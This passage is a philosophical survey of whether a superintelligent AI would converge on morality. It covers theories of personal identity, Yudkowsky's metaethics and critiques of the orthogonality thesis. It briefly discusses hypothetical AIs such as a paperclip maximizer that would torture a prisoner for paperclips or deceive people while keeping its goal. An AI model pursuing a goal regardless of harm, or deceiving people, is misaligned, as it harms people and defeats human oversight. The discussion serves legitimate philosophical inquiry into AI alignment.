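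One objection is that only people who exist can wonder why they exist. Zuboff replies that on the ordinary view it was still far more likely that someone else would be here instead of you. But the guests in the hotel comparison exist before the game starts, so each of them can be lucky or unlucky. On the ordinary view, no unconceived people were waiting to exist, so nobody missed out when a different sperm fertilized the egg. Zuboff seems to need such people for your existence to be lucky.

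### From no separate self to no favourites

Zuboff infers that self-interest should extend to all conscious organisms. This follows easily if he is right about the self, because a selfish mind would want to prevent your pain for the same reason it wants to prevent its own.

Müller intends his argument to work on either the open or the empty view. In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, he says that your past and future selves are related to you in the same way as any other organism. He concludes that you have no logical basis for preferring your own viewpoint or satisfaction, or even for trusting your own reasoning over that of others who reason equally well. He expects a superintelligence to find all this obvious and to give weight to every sentient being's good and bad feelings.

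The claim about past and future selves is too strong. Tomorrow Ruth, unlike a stranger, will remember what she did today and may finish what she started. She might care about those connections even if she doesn't believe in a lasting self. Müller would need a separate argument that they don't matter, because that doesn't follow from the self being unreal.

One commenter objected that there is no logical basis for *not* privileging your own viewpoint either, and that most organisms evolved to privilege theirs. Another defended Müller by arguing that we are not objectively more important than other people, so we shouldn't believe that we are. But someone can be selfish without that belief, just as most parents who buy presents for their own children don't think those children are objectively more important than the ones next door.

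Gómez-Emilsson, who also expects a superintelligence to see through closed individualism, argues that a mind that sought the truth about everything except its own identity wouldn't be superintelligent. That seems reasonable. But he also told the Future of Life Institute that what exists and what is valuable are different questions, and that two open individualists could still disagree about value. If so, a correct theory of the self doesn't tell a mind what to aim for. He thinks careful inquiry also leads to hedonism, but that is a separate argument.

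### The egocentric illusion

Each of us experiences a world arranged around our own body. Pearce calls the resulting sense that the world centres on oneself the "egocentric delusion", and in his version of the argument it spread because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes. On LessWrong he observed that a person might sacrifice a small country rather than lose their child, because the child seems inherently more important than a faraway place they know little about.

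Pearce said on the podcast that we mistakenly think of other people as objects that have feelings, whereas each of us knows our own experience from the inside. The Hogan sisters, conjoined twins who share a bridge of brain tissue, can each experience some of what the other experiences. Pearce expects that if many minds could merge like this, they would come to treat each other's interests as belonging to different aspects of themselves.

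This sounds like open individualism, which Pearce (2019) rejects along with closed individualism. In *One for All and All for One*, he writes "I think empty individualism is true." He can't see how all subjects could be one when they differ so much. Nor does he think that anyone stays the same over time, since a typical protein in the brain has a half-life of only 12 to 14 days. He suggests that it might be less misleading to give each momentary David Pearce a number. A reader objected that protein turnover is irrelevant because open individualism is a claim about awareness, not about what bodies are made of.

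Pearce's ethical sympathies are still with open individualism. He thinks people would be more civilised if they believed it, because they would see the pig in a factory farm as themselves and regard selfishness as self-harm. He thinks empty individualism would lead to "fecklessness, irresponsibility and overly-demanding feats of altruism". He thinks benevolent egomaniacs, who firmly believe in their own lasting selves, will most likely save the world.

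This makes it harder for him to argue that a superintelligence would be impartial. He suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence won't have a false theory of identity. By his own account, it would then be an empty individualist, and couldn't reason that it should spare the pig because it is the pig.

### Jane, Jill and the cow

Pearce joined the LessWrong argument because *Decision Theory FAQ* treated an agent called Jane, who chooses a burger, as a model of rationality. He pointed out that a cow's preference not to have its throat slit is much stronger than Jane's preference for a burger. He contrasted Jane with Jill, who weighs the cow's preference as well as her own.

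Suppose the burger is worth 1 to Jane and the cow's life is worth 100 to the cow. Jill calculates 1 − 100 = −99 and orders something else. Jane counts only the burger's value to herself, so she eats it.

Pearce said that Jane misdescribes the world. Her own wish is vivid to her and the cow's is dim, and she mistakes this limit on what she can feel for evidence of whose wish matters more. He thought an accurate model of the world would have to give every perspective impartial weight.

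Yudkowsky answered that Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She models the world accurately, then chooses whatever leads to the most burgers eaten by Jane. We could decide to call only altruists rational, but altruists and egoists would still use mostly the same methods to find out what is true and to get what they want.

Jane would be making a mistake if she thought the cow's life was worth only 2 to the cow, and Pearce is probably right that many people who eat burgers make a mistake like this. But correcting the number wouldn't change Jane's choice, because she gives the cow's wish no more weight than Clippy gives to suffering. A real person might start to give the cow's wish some weight, but then what they cared about would have changed as well as their estimate.

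Pearce had a better argument, which compares the cow with Jane's future self. Jane can't feel the hardship she will face in old age any more than she can feel the cow's fear, yet most of us would call her irrational if she emptied her pension fund to buy burgers. Pearce argues that if she should allow for her limited grasp of her own future experience, she should also allow for her limited grasp of the cow's.

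One commenter replied that it isn't arbitrary to treat a person as a single agent over time, because people can make enforceable contracts, and those who give equal weight to everyone's wishes risk losing out to those who don't. Pearce answered that slaveholders could have left slaves out of their decision theory on the same grounds. This is a good answer, since someone's lack of power doesn't show that their interests don't matter.

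Jane can still say that she cares about her future self and not about cows. She is inconsistent only if her reason for saving also applies to cows. If her only reason was a belief in a lasting self, Pearce's argument removes that reason, and she could become consistent by spending her pension, without starting to care about cows.

### Cow Satan

A commenter called Kyre asked Pearce to consider "cow satan", who understands a cow's wish not to die better than any cow ever has. He has studied the subject for centuries and has virtually experienced being slaughtered. He still gives the cow's wish no weight when he chooses to eat a burger.

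Pearce thought Cow Satan was impossible because the idea contains a hidden contradiction. He had already said that two agents who knew all the same first-person facts would be unlikely to disagree, just as two mirror-touch synaesthetes would be unlikely to have a fist fight. Another commenter replied that actions depend on motives as well as perceptions, so agents could share all their perceptions and still fight.

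Imagining Cow Satan doesn't show that he is possible. As someone in the thread pointed out, we can also imagine an invisible unicorn, because we don't have to fill in the details. But Pearce has to say where the contradiction is. He answers that anyone who fully grasped the cow's terror would weigh it as if it were their own. This answer depends on his earlier claim that understanding a feeling means being moved by it, and a theory of the self adds little.

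Even if Cow Satan became an open individualist and decided that he *was* the cow, he would spare it only if he cared about his own suffering, and Kyre could add that he doesn't. Similarly, many smokers know they are damaging their own lungs and keep smoking.

A superintelligence that weighed interests impartially might still not protect us. Pearce conceded to Yudkowsky that if a shortage of paperclips caused a machine superhuman anguish, the machine would be entitled to put its anguish ahead of mere human despair.

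### Acting from somewhere

Another commenter objected that an agent with a body can't take a view from nowhere. You can give your neighbour $10 and be fairly sure they will receive it, but it is harder to help someone on the other side of the world. A robot is at the centre of its own world because its sensors and moving parts are there.

Pearce replied that an ideally rational agent needn't consider suffering too far away for her to affect, but that the cow is within Jane's reach. Someone else added that even the most altruistic person sees everything from their own position. These are good replies, since Jill can help her neighbour first because it is easier, without thinking that her neighbour matters more.

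But the objection does make "illusion" seem the wrong word. Jane is at the centre of what she can see, and she doesn't conclude that she is at the centre of the universe. Pearce agreed that few people believe this outright, but thought that our treatment of other creatures reveals a hidden bias. That may be so, but it may also show only that we care more about ourselves, which isn't a false belief.

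### Losing the self without gaining concern for others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that you seem to be justified in having special concern for a future person only if that person will be you. If a selfish mind stopped believing that anyone in the future would be itself, it might stop being prudent without becoming kind. On the strict empty view, none of the consequences of your actions will happen to you, so a mind that cared only about itself could conclude that it had no reason to save for a pension or help a cow.

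Gómez-Emilsson thinks depersonalization, a condition in which someone stops feeling like a person, is probably closer to how empty individualism would feel than ordinary experience is. He says it often makes people feel unable to make choices. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and it doesn't suggest that losing the self automatically leads to benevolence.

The best reply is that people already make sacrifices for their future selves. Herrán (2021) argues in *Empty, Open and Closed Individualism* that both the empty and the open view support altruism by expanding self-interest. If tomorrow's Ruth is strictly someone else, today's Ruth helps another person whenever she goes to bed early, and she can reasonably ask why she should help only that person. Parfit wrote that after he stopped believing in a deep, separate self, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about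 the lives of others.

However, a mind could undergo the first change without the second. Herrán's reasoning may appeal to someone who intends to go on caring about their future selves, but it doesn't show that they have to care about them.

The empty and open views may also favour different kinds of impartiality. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that on the empty view, a moment of agony is the whole existence of whoever suffers it, so no later happiness can make up for it. That supports giving priority to preventing suffering. On the open view, the same subject has both the agony and the later happiness, and might accept the trade. A superintelligence that saw through closed individualism would still have to choose between these views before it knew how much suffering to allow.

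### Goals that were never about the self

The argument is strongest when applied to a mind that wants happiness for itself and believes it is a lasting, separate subject. Discovering that open individualism was true would give that mind a selfish reason to help everyone, whereas if it discovered that empty individualism was true, it would at least have to reconsider what it wanted.

But even a selfish machine might not have a goal of this kind. A programmer could tell it to maximise the reward signal in one particular computer, just as Yudkowsky's Jane wants burgers to go into one particular mouth. The machine could identify that computer without a theory of the self, so it wouldn't have to change its goal if it learned that selves were unreal.

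Gómez-Emilsson describes a machine that will make a new copy of you in exchange for a year of your life. If you want to be as happy as possible, you need to know whether the copy would be you. He adds that you wouldn't need to know this if you cared only about replication, because you could count the copies. Clippy doesn't need to know either, because its goal doesn't depend on who makes the paperclips. It would melt down its own body for wire if that increased the total, so it has no bias toward itself to give up.

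One commenter tried to extend the argument to Clippy, reasoning that a rational agent has to be objective and that nothing is objectively special about paperclips. But Clippy's goal doesn't depend on believing that paperclips are special.

Someone also asked Müller which part of the program would fail if a robot used its own viewpoint anyway. He accepted that people could build such a robot, but said that a general superintelligence left to its own will would take a "God's eye view". To get a machine that doesn't favour itself, he has to rely on his claim that good and bad feelings are the only real values.

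Some people stop putting themselves first without becoming kind, such as those willing to die for a cause that involves killing others.

Gómez-Emilsson said on the podcast that he didn't know whether a mind that had never cared about its own identity could reach an impartial view. He thought people usually reach one by first caring about themselves and then changing their minds about who they are.

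## Yudkowsky's view that morality is true but does not compel every mind

Yudkowsky held a view very similar to Pearce's before he argued against him. In the 1990s he expected a superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. He told Pearce in 2013 that he "used to be a Pearcean" and that he had definitely rejected the view in 2003. He still thinks it is true that torture is wrong, but he no longer thinks this truth would motivate every mind that learned it.

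### The view he gave up

In a November 1996 message to a transhumanist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) as fast as possible. In another message the following October, *Ethics and Morality* (1997), he wrote that "Right and wrong are objective facts". He compared them to complex numbers, which physics needs even though nobody can picture 2 + 3i cows, and he thought ethics might be just as foreign to human minds.

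In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would follow the same reasoning and do it. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. Bostrom (1998) also thought that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by "good" and "right", but that we would still have to give it a moral system. Yudkowsky thought these two claims conflicted, because a machine that could recognise good and bad wouldn't need a moral system built in. Yudkowsky's later theory explains how Bostrom's two claims could both be true.

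In *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. Under this definition, any superintelligence would be moral, whatever it did to humans.

A month later, in *Re: FAQ Additions*, Yudkowsky (1999) told Bostrom that posthumans "will find their own goals" whatever goals they start with, and offered what he called a formal result. Suppose an AI gives a probability *p* to the claim that some goal is really worth pursuing. An action A has value V(A) if the claim is true, and every action has a value of zero if it is false. The expected value of A is then *p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × V(A). When the AI compares two actions, *p* multiplies the value of both, so it can't affect which has the higher expected value. The AI can therefore act as if a worthwhile goal exists, even if it starts with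 no goals.

But V(A) could be the suffering that A prevents or the paperclips that it produces, and nothing in the calculation favours either. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that equal values cancel out whether they are all zero or all 100. He also says he had assumed, without noticing, that "should" was pure compellingness, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had considered the feeling of pleasure one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself, and had thought that explaining it might require new physics.

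Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 when he was thinking about Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls realising that Atkins would probably prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life turned out to be meaningless, so he wanted a backup morality for that case. To design one, he had to think about how to write a morality into a program instead of leaving the AI to discover it.

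According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky finally gave up his old view while planning a science-fiction story involving a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to happen. The effect has no thoughts or wishes, but it steers events, as human intelligence and natural selection do. He came to see a mind as machinery that steers the future towards whatever its utility function ranks highest, and realized that any utility function would work. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He says he isn't sure of the year or order of these events.

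### Why no argument moves every mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Some such claims are still true. For example, none of these minds could finish listing the prime numbers, because there are infinitely many.

Yudkowsky's better argument describes how to build a mind that rejects an argument another mind accepts. Suppose a transistor in some mind puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man hidden under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. The argument would convince this second mind only if a little blue woman, whom nobody built, appeared and strangled the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes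 that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how the mind processes it.

Yudkowsky thinks that no subject, including science, has arguments that compel every possible mind. If you draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count for each colour, gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. A mind that started with different assumptions about the barrel could obey the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. A later LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, points out that such minds don't threaten the objectivity of mathematics or science, and asks why they should threaten the objectivity of morality.

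Critics on LessWrong replied that people who call a proof compelling never meant that it would convince a lunatic or a pocket calculator. The complaint is fair, because the mind with the grey man is defective, and with enough grey men it couldn't think at all. To defend the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky needs to show that a mind can be highly intelligent and still unmoved by morality.

If Clippy rejected arithmetic, it would order the wrong amount of wire and make fewer paperclips. Morality differs from mathematics in this respect, because Clippy may make just as many paperclips if it knows that torture is wrong and tortures people anyway.

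In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky explains how a mind could know a moral truth and not act on it. He starts from Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a tortoise accepts some premises and agrees that a conclusion follows from them, but won't draw it. Achilles keeps adding premises, but this doesn't help because the tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions.

Suppose a machine believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The machine will do nothing unless it has a mechanism that sends fuzzle actions to its motors. Teaching it that acting on fuzzle beliefs is itself fuzzle only gives it another belief. Clippy has a similar mechanism, but it responds to expected paperclips.

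### The pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* is a parable about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, but the reader soon works out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and it took centuries for the species to see that he was wrong, since 91 = 7 × 13. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103, since 19 × 103 = 1,957.

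Most pebblesorters aren't worried about building a superintelligence, because they assume that a brain the size of a planet could never think a heap of 8 was correct. The reader can see that such a mind would know 8 isn't prime but might still build heaps of 8, or no heaps at all.

The pebblesorters also have relativists, who infer from the long history of disagreement that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) attributes similar reasoning to Sextus Empiricus, who inferred that nothing is good or bad by nature from the fact that people call the same thing both. The relativists in the parable are wrong, because 91 is 7 times 13 whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky similarly believes in moral error and moral progress, but not that every intelligent mind would care about them.

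The parable illustrates this position but does not prove it. A realist will say that suffering, unlike a composite heap, gives everyone a reason to act.

### "Right" as a fixed standard

Yudkowsky sets out the theory in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He asks us to imagine someone whose brain automatically divides the number of things in a group by five and notices the remainder. To her, seventeen apples would look "remainder-2-ish", just as two apples would. She might wrongly think this was a physical property, like electric charge. But 17 divided by 5 really does leave a remainder of 2, and anyone who said 3 would be mistaken.

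Yudkowsky thinks our brains also calculate rightness, by a much longer procedure. It includes questions such as whether the child survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. Nobody could write the whole procedure down. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so we can be wrong about what is right, as Biko was about 91. Happiness is only one item in the procedure, so he rejects hedonism too.

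Yudkowsky uses "wrong" as a function whose only input is an act and which always applies the same standard. If the function also took a person as an input, its output would depend on whether that person's values condemn the act.

Suppose some guards can torture a prisoner called Omar, and consider three judges:

- Ana has ordinary human values. When she says "torture is wrong", she means that a certain standard, which we can call H, condemns it. H does condemn it, so what she says is true.
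- Clippy can work out what H condemns, so it would do well in an ethics exam. It chooses actions by counting paperclips, and if torturing Omar would yield ten extra paperclips, it will torture him. It has made no mistake about H or about paperclips.
- Ana then takes a pill that replaces her values with a standard K, which approves of torture. She now wants to torture Omar and says that it is right. If she still means what the rest of us mean by "right", what she says is false. If she now uses the word to refer to K, what she says is true, but it doesn't contradict us.

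It would still be wrong for Ana to torture Omar after taking the pill. When we call it wrong, we are speaking our own language, so "wrong" refers to H. H takes account of what happens to Omar, and the pill does not make torture hurt him any less. With the two-input version, the pill would have made torture right for Ana.

Yudkowsky also answers Moore's open question. When someone asks why happiness is good, he thinks they are asking why happiness meets a standard that already includes happiness. This is like asking why 4 = 4, and it seems deep only because we can't see the standard we are using. A realist could object that someone who doubts the whole standard isn't asking anything so trivial. Yudkowsky would reply that the doubter can judge the standard only by the sense of rightness they already have.

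As a young man, Yudkowsky thought he had a duty to obey an external morality if he found one. He now questions what good such a morality would do us. If a great light in the sky told us that pain is better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to obey, and he thinks we would have no moral reason to.

### Cognitivism without realism

Yudkowsky told Pearce that he was "a moral cognitivist but not a moral realist". He is a cognitivist because he thinks moral judgments are true or false. He used "moral realism" to mean that some facts motivate any mind that knows them, a view he attributed to Pearce and to his younger self.

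Philosophers rarely use the term that way, and they don't agree on what it does mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes the remark that a philosopher who declares herself a realist has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". Bensinger answered Yudkowsky with a list of things that "moral realism" might mean:

1. **Minimal realism.** Moral claims can be true or false, and some are true. Yudkowsky accepts this.
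2. **Factual realism.** Their truth depends partly on how the world is, and not only on definitions. Yudkowsky accepts this too. Even if "suffering is bad" were true by definition, whether punching people is bad would depend on whether it makes them suffer.
3. **Correspondence realism.** Believing a moral claim isn't enough to make it true. The pill example shows that Yudkowsky agrees.
4. **Transexperientialism.** Moral facts can depend on things that could never affect anyone's experience. Bensinger didn't think this mattered to the dispute.
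5. **Unconditionalism.** One foundation for morality is objectively the right one, and not just according to itself or to some person. Yudkowsky's theory leaves no room for this, because "the right one" would itself refer to H. Bensinger thought Pearce's view was somewhere near here.
6. **Non-naturalism.** Moral facts are objective and of a special kind, distinct from anything physics describes. Yudkowsky rejects this.

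Bensinger suspected that Yudkowsky's real target was an extreme form of non-naturalism, in which moral entities act on the physical world and force minds to have certain intuitions. Yudkowsky replied that the list didn't capture how things seem to Pearce, who finds happiness compelling and infers that anyone who knew happiness would find it compelling too. Bensinger suggested calling that view "naïve realism" or "magical absolutism", and thought Yudkowsky might lose readers by rejecting the realist label, since some would like the same theory if he called it realism.

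Yudkowsky could also have kept his old definition of "right" and become an error theorist. If something is right only when it can motivate every mind, and nothing can, then nothing is right. He dropped the requirement instead, because he didn't think an old confusion should make him indifferent between a universe of happiness and a universe of paperclips. That seems sensible, but it is a decision about how to use a word, and an error theorist could accept the same facts and still say that nothing is right.

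### Whether this is relativism under another name

Many readers accused Yudkowsky of relativism. If "right" refers to H because humans happen to run H, then morality seems to depend on us.

One commenter summarized what Yudkowsky seems to mean. "Right" means something like "promotes certain goods", and those goods don't include anyone's approval. The speaker's values help determine what the word means, but they don't make acts right. Similarly, English speakers decided which number "seventeen" names, but not that the number is prime.

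This is a good reply to ordinary relativism, on which torture would be right for anyone whose values or culture approved of it. But Ana can say the same things after taking the pill, when her "right" refers to K. She can truly say that torture would still be K-right if nobody had taken the pill. Yudkowsky can call her a torturer and try to stop her, but he can't point to anything outside both standards that favours his.

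Another commenter said they understood that "right" names a fixed standard, but worried that this standard is one very specific calculation out of an enormous number of possible ones. Yudkowsky agrees that it is, but doesn't think this should bother us. Someone who wants unconditionalism will still feel that something is missing. To use this against the orthogonality thesis, however, they would also have to show that the missing thing would motivate Clippy.

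### People whose standards differ

The theory has more trouble explaining disagreement between people. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that if Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, each seems to be reporting what their own standard implies. Both reports could be true, and then Bob and Sally wouldn't be disagreeing.

Yudkowsky answered that Bob can't directly know what his own standard implies. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, be confused about consciousness, or still be influenced by his religious upbringing after deciding that he shouldn't be. When Bob and Sally argue, each is estimating what they would conclude if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, and they may well be estimating the same thing.

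This view works if human standards would converge. Yudkowsky hopes they would because people have much the same brain design and share intuitions about things like symmetry. If three people find a pie, for example, all of them will think of taking a third each. But a reader of *The Meaning of Right* doubted that different people's values add up to the same calculation, and thought the differences would become obvious once anyone spelled the calculation out.

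Pearce and Rawlette, for example, disagree about whether a vast, joyful city could justify the torment of one child. Suppose they learned every relevant fact, heard every argument and still disagreed. On Yudkowsky's view, Pearce's "wrong" would then refer to one standard and Rawlette's to another, and each could correctly judge the city by their own standard. But most people would think they were still disagreeing about the child.

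Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept this result for humans. He says we should reserve the thought "we have nothing to argue about" for paperclip maximizers, and that even a psychopath shares our standard if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that cured him. But he allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. He also says that if a psychopath insists on having the whole pie, fairness still means a third each. That is a reasonable reply in a dispute over a pie, but it doesn't explain whose standard the word "fairness" refers to when well-informed people differ.

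Yudkowsky was similarly firm with a commenter called Roko, who wanted a future AI to act only on the considered wishes of people with a philosophical outlook like his own. Yudkowsky replied that Roko was far too confident in his own wisdom, and that the plan should be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes had carried it out. Another reader asked what "wiser" meant here if no morality exists apart from the calculations in our heads. Yudkowsky can say that a wiser view is one closer to the conclusions we would reach after more thought, but that again assumes we would reach roughly the same conclusions.

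### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a similar problem for the Cornell realists, who thought that "good" names a natural property much as "water" names H₂O.

They adapted Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. On Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "no, it's XYZ", both are right, because they use the same word for different stuff. Once they learn that the two liquids are different chemicals, they have nothing left to argue about.

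The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They praise, blame, feel guilty and try to do what they call right. But a different standard governs their use of the words. Suppose our standard, when fully worked out, approves of breaking a promise if this does slightly more good overall, and theirs forbids it. Two people, one from each planet, discuss whether Tom should keep such a promise. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things. But they seem to disagree about what Tom should do, and learning how each planet uses the word wouldn't settle the disagreement. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words don't refer in the way that "water" does.

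Yudkowsky's theory appears to face the same objection, since it ties the meaning of "right" to the standard the speaker's mind actually uses. He accepts a version of the consequence for machines, saying that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer want different things but don't disagree about anything. This is plausible because neither machine uses words like "ought" to argue with anyone. It is harder to accept about the twins, because they do use such words to argue.

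Yudkowsky could answer that the twins and the humans are in conflict but do not disagree about a fact. Each side wants Tom to do something different, and they can bargain or fight over it, as Yudkowsky suggests we might in the case of the psychopath and the pie. He could also answer that both standards include openness to argument, so the two sides could move closer together, and their subjects may overlap more than the story suggests. If we stipulate that the two sides would never move closer, Yudkowsky probably has to accept that they are talking about different things, and to explain the appearance of disagreement by our habit of translating anyone's action-guiding word as "right".

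That is a real problem for Yudkowsky's account of what moral words mean, but it doesn't undermine his prediction about Clippy or help the critics of the orthogonality thesis. Some philosophers respond to Moral Twin Earth by becoming non-cognitivists, who deny that there are moral facts for a superintelligence to discover. Others say that "right" names a non-natural property that people on both planets are trying to describe, but they would still have to show that Clippy would care about that property.

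### What realists need not claim

Realists can also reply that they never held that moral truths compel every mind. Sinhababu, for example, thinks that suffering is objectively bad and that a mind could know this without wanting to prevent it, so the grey man is not an objection to this kind of realism.

One of Yudkowsky's critics distinguished two senses of "compelling". If a compelling argument is one that would in fact persuade everybody, then no moral argument is compelling, and hardly any philosopher has thought otherwise. But a realist may mean that anyone who rejected the argument would be making a mistake in reasoning, like someone who accepts the premises of a valid proof but denies its conclusion. Engineering a mind that rejects the argument doesn't show that the argument can be rejected without error.

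A defender of Yudkowsky asked for an explanation of "rationally committed" that didn't just use synonyms. The request is reasonable because the realist's objection depends on what mistake Clippy is supposed to be making. If the mistake would make Clippy worse at predicting events or finding plans, the realist has made a claim about machines that engineers could test. If Clippy is only failing to respond to moral reasons, its mistake is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, as is Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays.

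Yudkowsky's posts therefore count against Pearce's position more than against academic moral realism. His later summaries don't always make this clear. In a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in Caplan (2016), his statement of the orthogonality thesis includes "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs would not be automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure about. Yudkowsky's claim about internalism is too strong. Ordinary internalism concerns only those who sincerely make moral judgments, so it is compatible with Clippy, which can predict our moral judgments without making any of its own.

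Yudkowsky is more careful in his Arbital article on the orthogonality thesis, where he says that the thesis contradicts only the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. He notes that most modern philosophers mean something weaker by "internalism". He also says that the thesis doesn't imply relativism, since we can't learn from watching Clippy whether paperclips are better justified than kindness.

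## The general argument from moral realism to moral superintelligence

A moral realist can object to the orthogonality thesis without saying anything about pleasure, pain or consciousness. If there are moral facts of any kind, a very intelligent mind seems well placed to discover them, as it would discover facts about chemistry. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out the argument roughly like this:

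1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Intelligence tends to produce true beliefs.
3. So intelligence tends to produce true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that an act is wrong gives an agent a reason and a motive not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

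This conclusion is about what is likely. It conflicts with Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. But a footnote exempts the weaker claim that at least one possible design is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, which is close to Bostrom's thesis.

One commenter objected that steps 2 to 4 describe tendencies, which may be weak or may run into opposing ones. Suppose that, across possible machines, true moral beliefs correlate strongly with both intelligence and good behaviour, at 0.7 each. The correlation between intelligence and good behaviour could still be as low as 0.7² − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02, for example if intelligent machines also found it easier to get away with behaving badly.

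### Adelstein's argument

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, made a similar case in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He starts with Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Adelstein thinks that if this man were fully rational, he would realize that the day doesn't affect how bad a pain is. Similarly, Adelstein thinks a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realize that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

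Bostrom answers that by intelligence he means only skill at prediction and planning. Adelstein replies that this skill is just one part of general reasoning. He sees no more reason to expect a machine to reason well only about means than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. He seems right about which subjects the machine could reason about. But a machine that reasons well about black holes ends up with true beliefs about them, and Clippy could likewise form true beliefs about ethics while keeping its original goal.

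Adelstein also compares ethics with mathematics. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there can't be a married bachelor. He thinks that if it can discover truths like these, which don't describe anything physical, it could discover moral truths too.

A commenter answered by comparing all possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent view of the world. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre. It can get rid of false views about what is possible, because these may turn out to be incoherent, but false moral views don't seem incoherent, and nothing marks the true centre as true. A machine that started in the wrong part of the web might therefore become more coherent without getting closer to the moral truth. Adelstein replied that reasoning can also let us grasp truths that our earlier beliefs didn't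 contain. He may be right about people, but he would have to show that any intelligent mind could do this, whatever beliefs it started with.

Adelstein is more persuasive when he argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, a common defense of the orthogonality thesis, proves little. We can just as easily imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything but rejects evolution, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist. However, Yudkowsky's argument relies on a description of how the machine would choose its plans, not on imagination. The two cases also differ, because a creationist machine would make bad predictions about bacteria, while nobody has identified a prediction that a paperclip maximizer would have to get wrong.

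Adelstein quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a paperclip maximizer would master moral philosophy to deceive us and never use it to question its goal. Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, and Aaronson concedes this: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

### How probable the premises must be

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that moral realism isn't enough by itself to make a superintelligence good. He lists three conditions, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order when they hold together:

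- **Realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
- **Knowability.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. Häggström calls this "moral cognitivism", which isn't the usual sense of the term.
- **Internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality will act on it. This is much stronger than ordinary internalism.

Adelstein thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true and puts his confidence in the orthogonality thesis near 50%, which leaves about a 50% chance that the thesis is false. If it can be false only when realism is true and the other two conditions hold, then 0.85 × *q* = 0.5, where *q* is the probability that both conditions hold given realism. So *q* is about 0.59. If the two conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 0.77.

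Adelstein also tries to raise his probability for realism above 85% with a wager. He says that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we may as well assume that it is true. He gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right. The chance that realism and the wager both fail is then 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, and he concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. This is a mistake, because even a good wager is only a reason to act as if realism were true. It doesn't make it more likely that there are moral facts for a machine to find, so the calculation should use 85%.

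Philosophers are more divided about these questions than Adelstein's numbers suggest. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 69% for cognitivism in its usual sense and 21% for non-cognitivism. On moral motivation, 41% favoured internalism, 39% externalism, and 12% were undecided.

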